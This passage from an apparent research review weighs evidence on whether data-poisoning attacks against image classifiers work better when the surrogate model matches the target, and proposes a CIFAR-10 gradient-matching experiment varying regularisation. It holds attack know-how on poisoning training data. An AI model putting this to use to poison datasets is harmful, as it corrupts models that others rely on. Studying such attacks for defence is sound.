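The ResNet50 result is less damaging than it looks because ResNet50 and ResNet18 were different targets, and one may be harder to poison than the other, whatever the surrogate. To measure the effect of matching, an experiment has to hold the target fixed and change the surrogate. Zhu and colleagues mostly compared many targets under one set of surrogates. Wang, Tian and colleagues changed the surrogate but used a single target, so they could not test whether a VGG16 surrogate is better for a VGG16 target.

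The exception for linear targets is harder to dismiss, because Demontis and colleagues tested every surrogate against every target. If simple surrogates worked better there because attacks were easier to optimise on them, the same could happen with deep networks, whose training is harder to optimise through.

Draganov and colleagues come closest to a full comparison on large models, with two teachers and four students, but the models differ in design, size and pretraining data at once. None of these studies of deep networks varied the strength of regularisation in both the surrogate and the target, which is the comparison behind the original rule. Someone could run it on CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, using a weak and a strong weight penalty for both the surrogate and the target and the same target images in all four combinations. If matching matters, the attack should succeed more often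 in the two matched combinations, after allowing for the fact that some target models are easier to poison and that poisons are easier to optimise on some surrogates.
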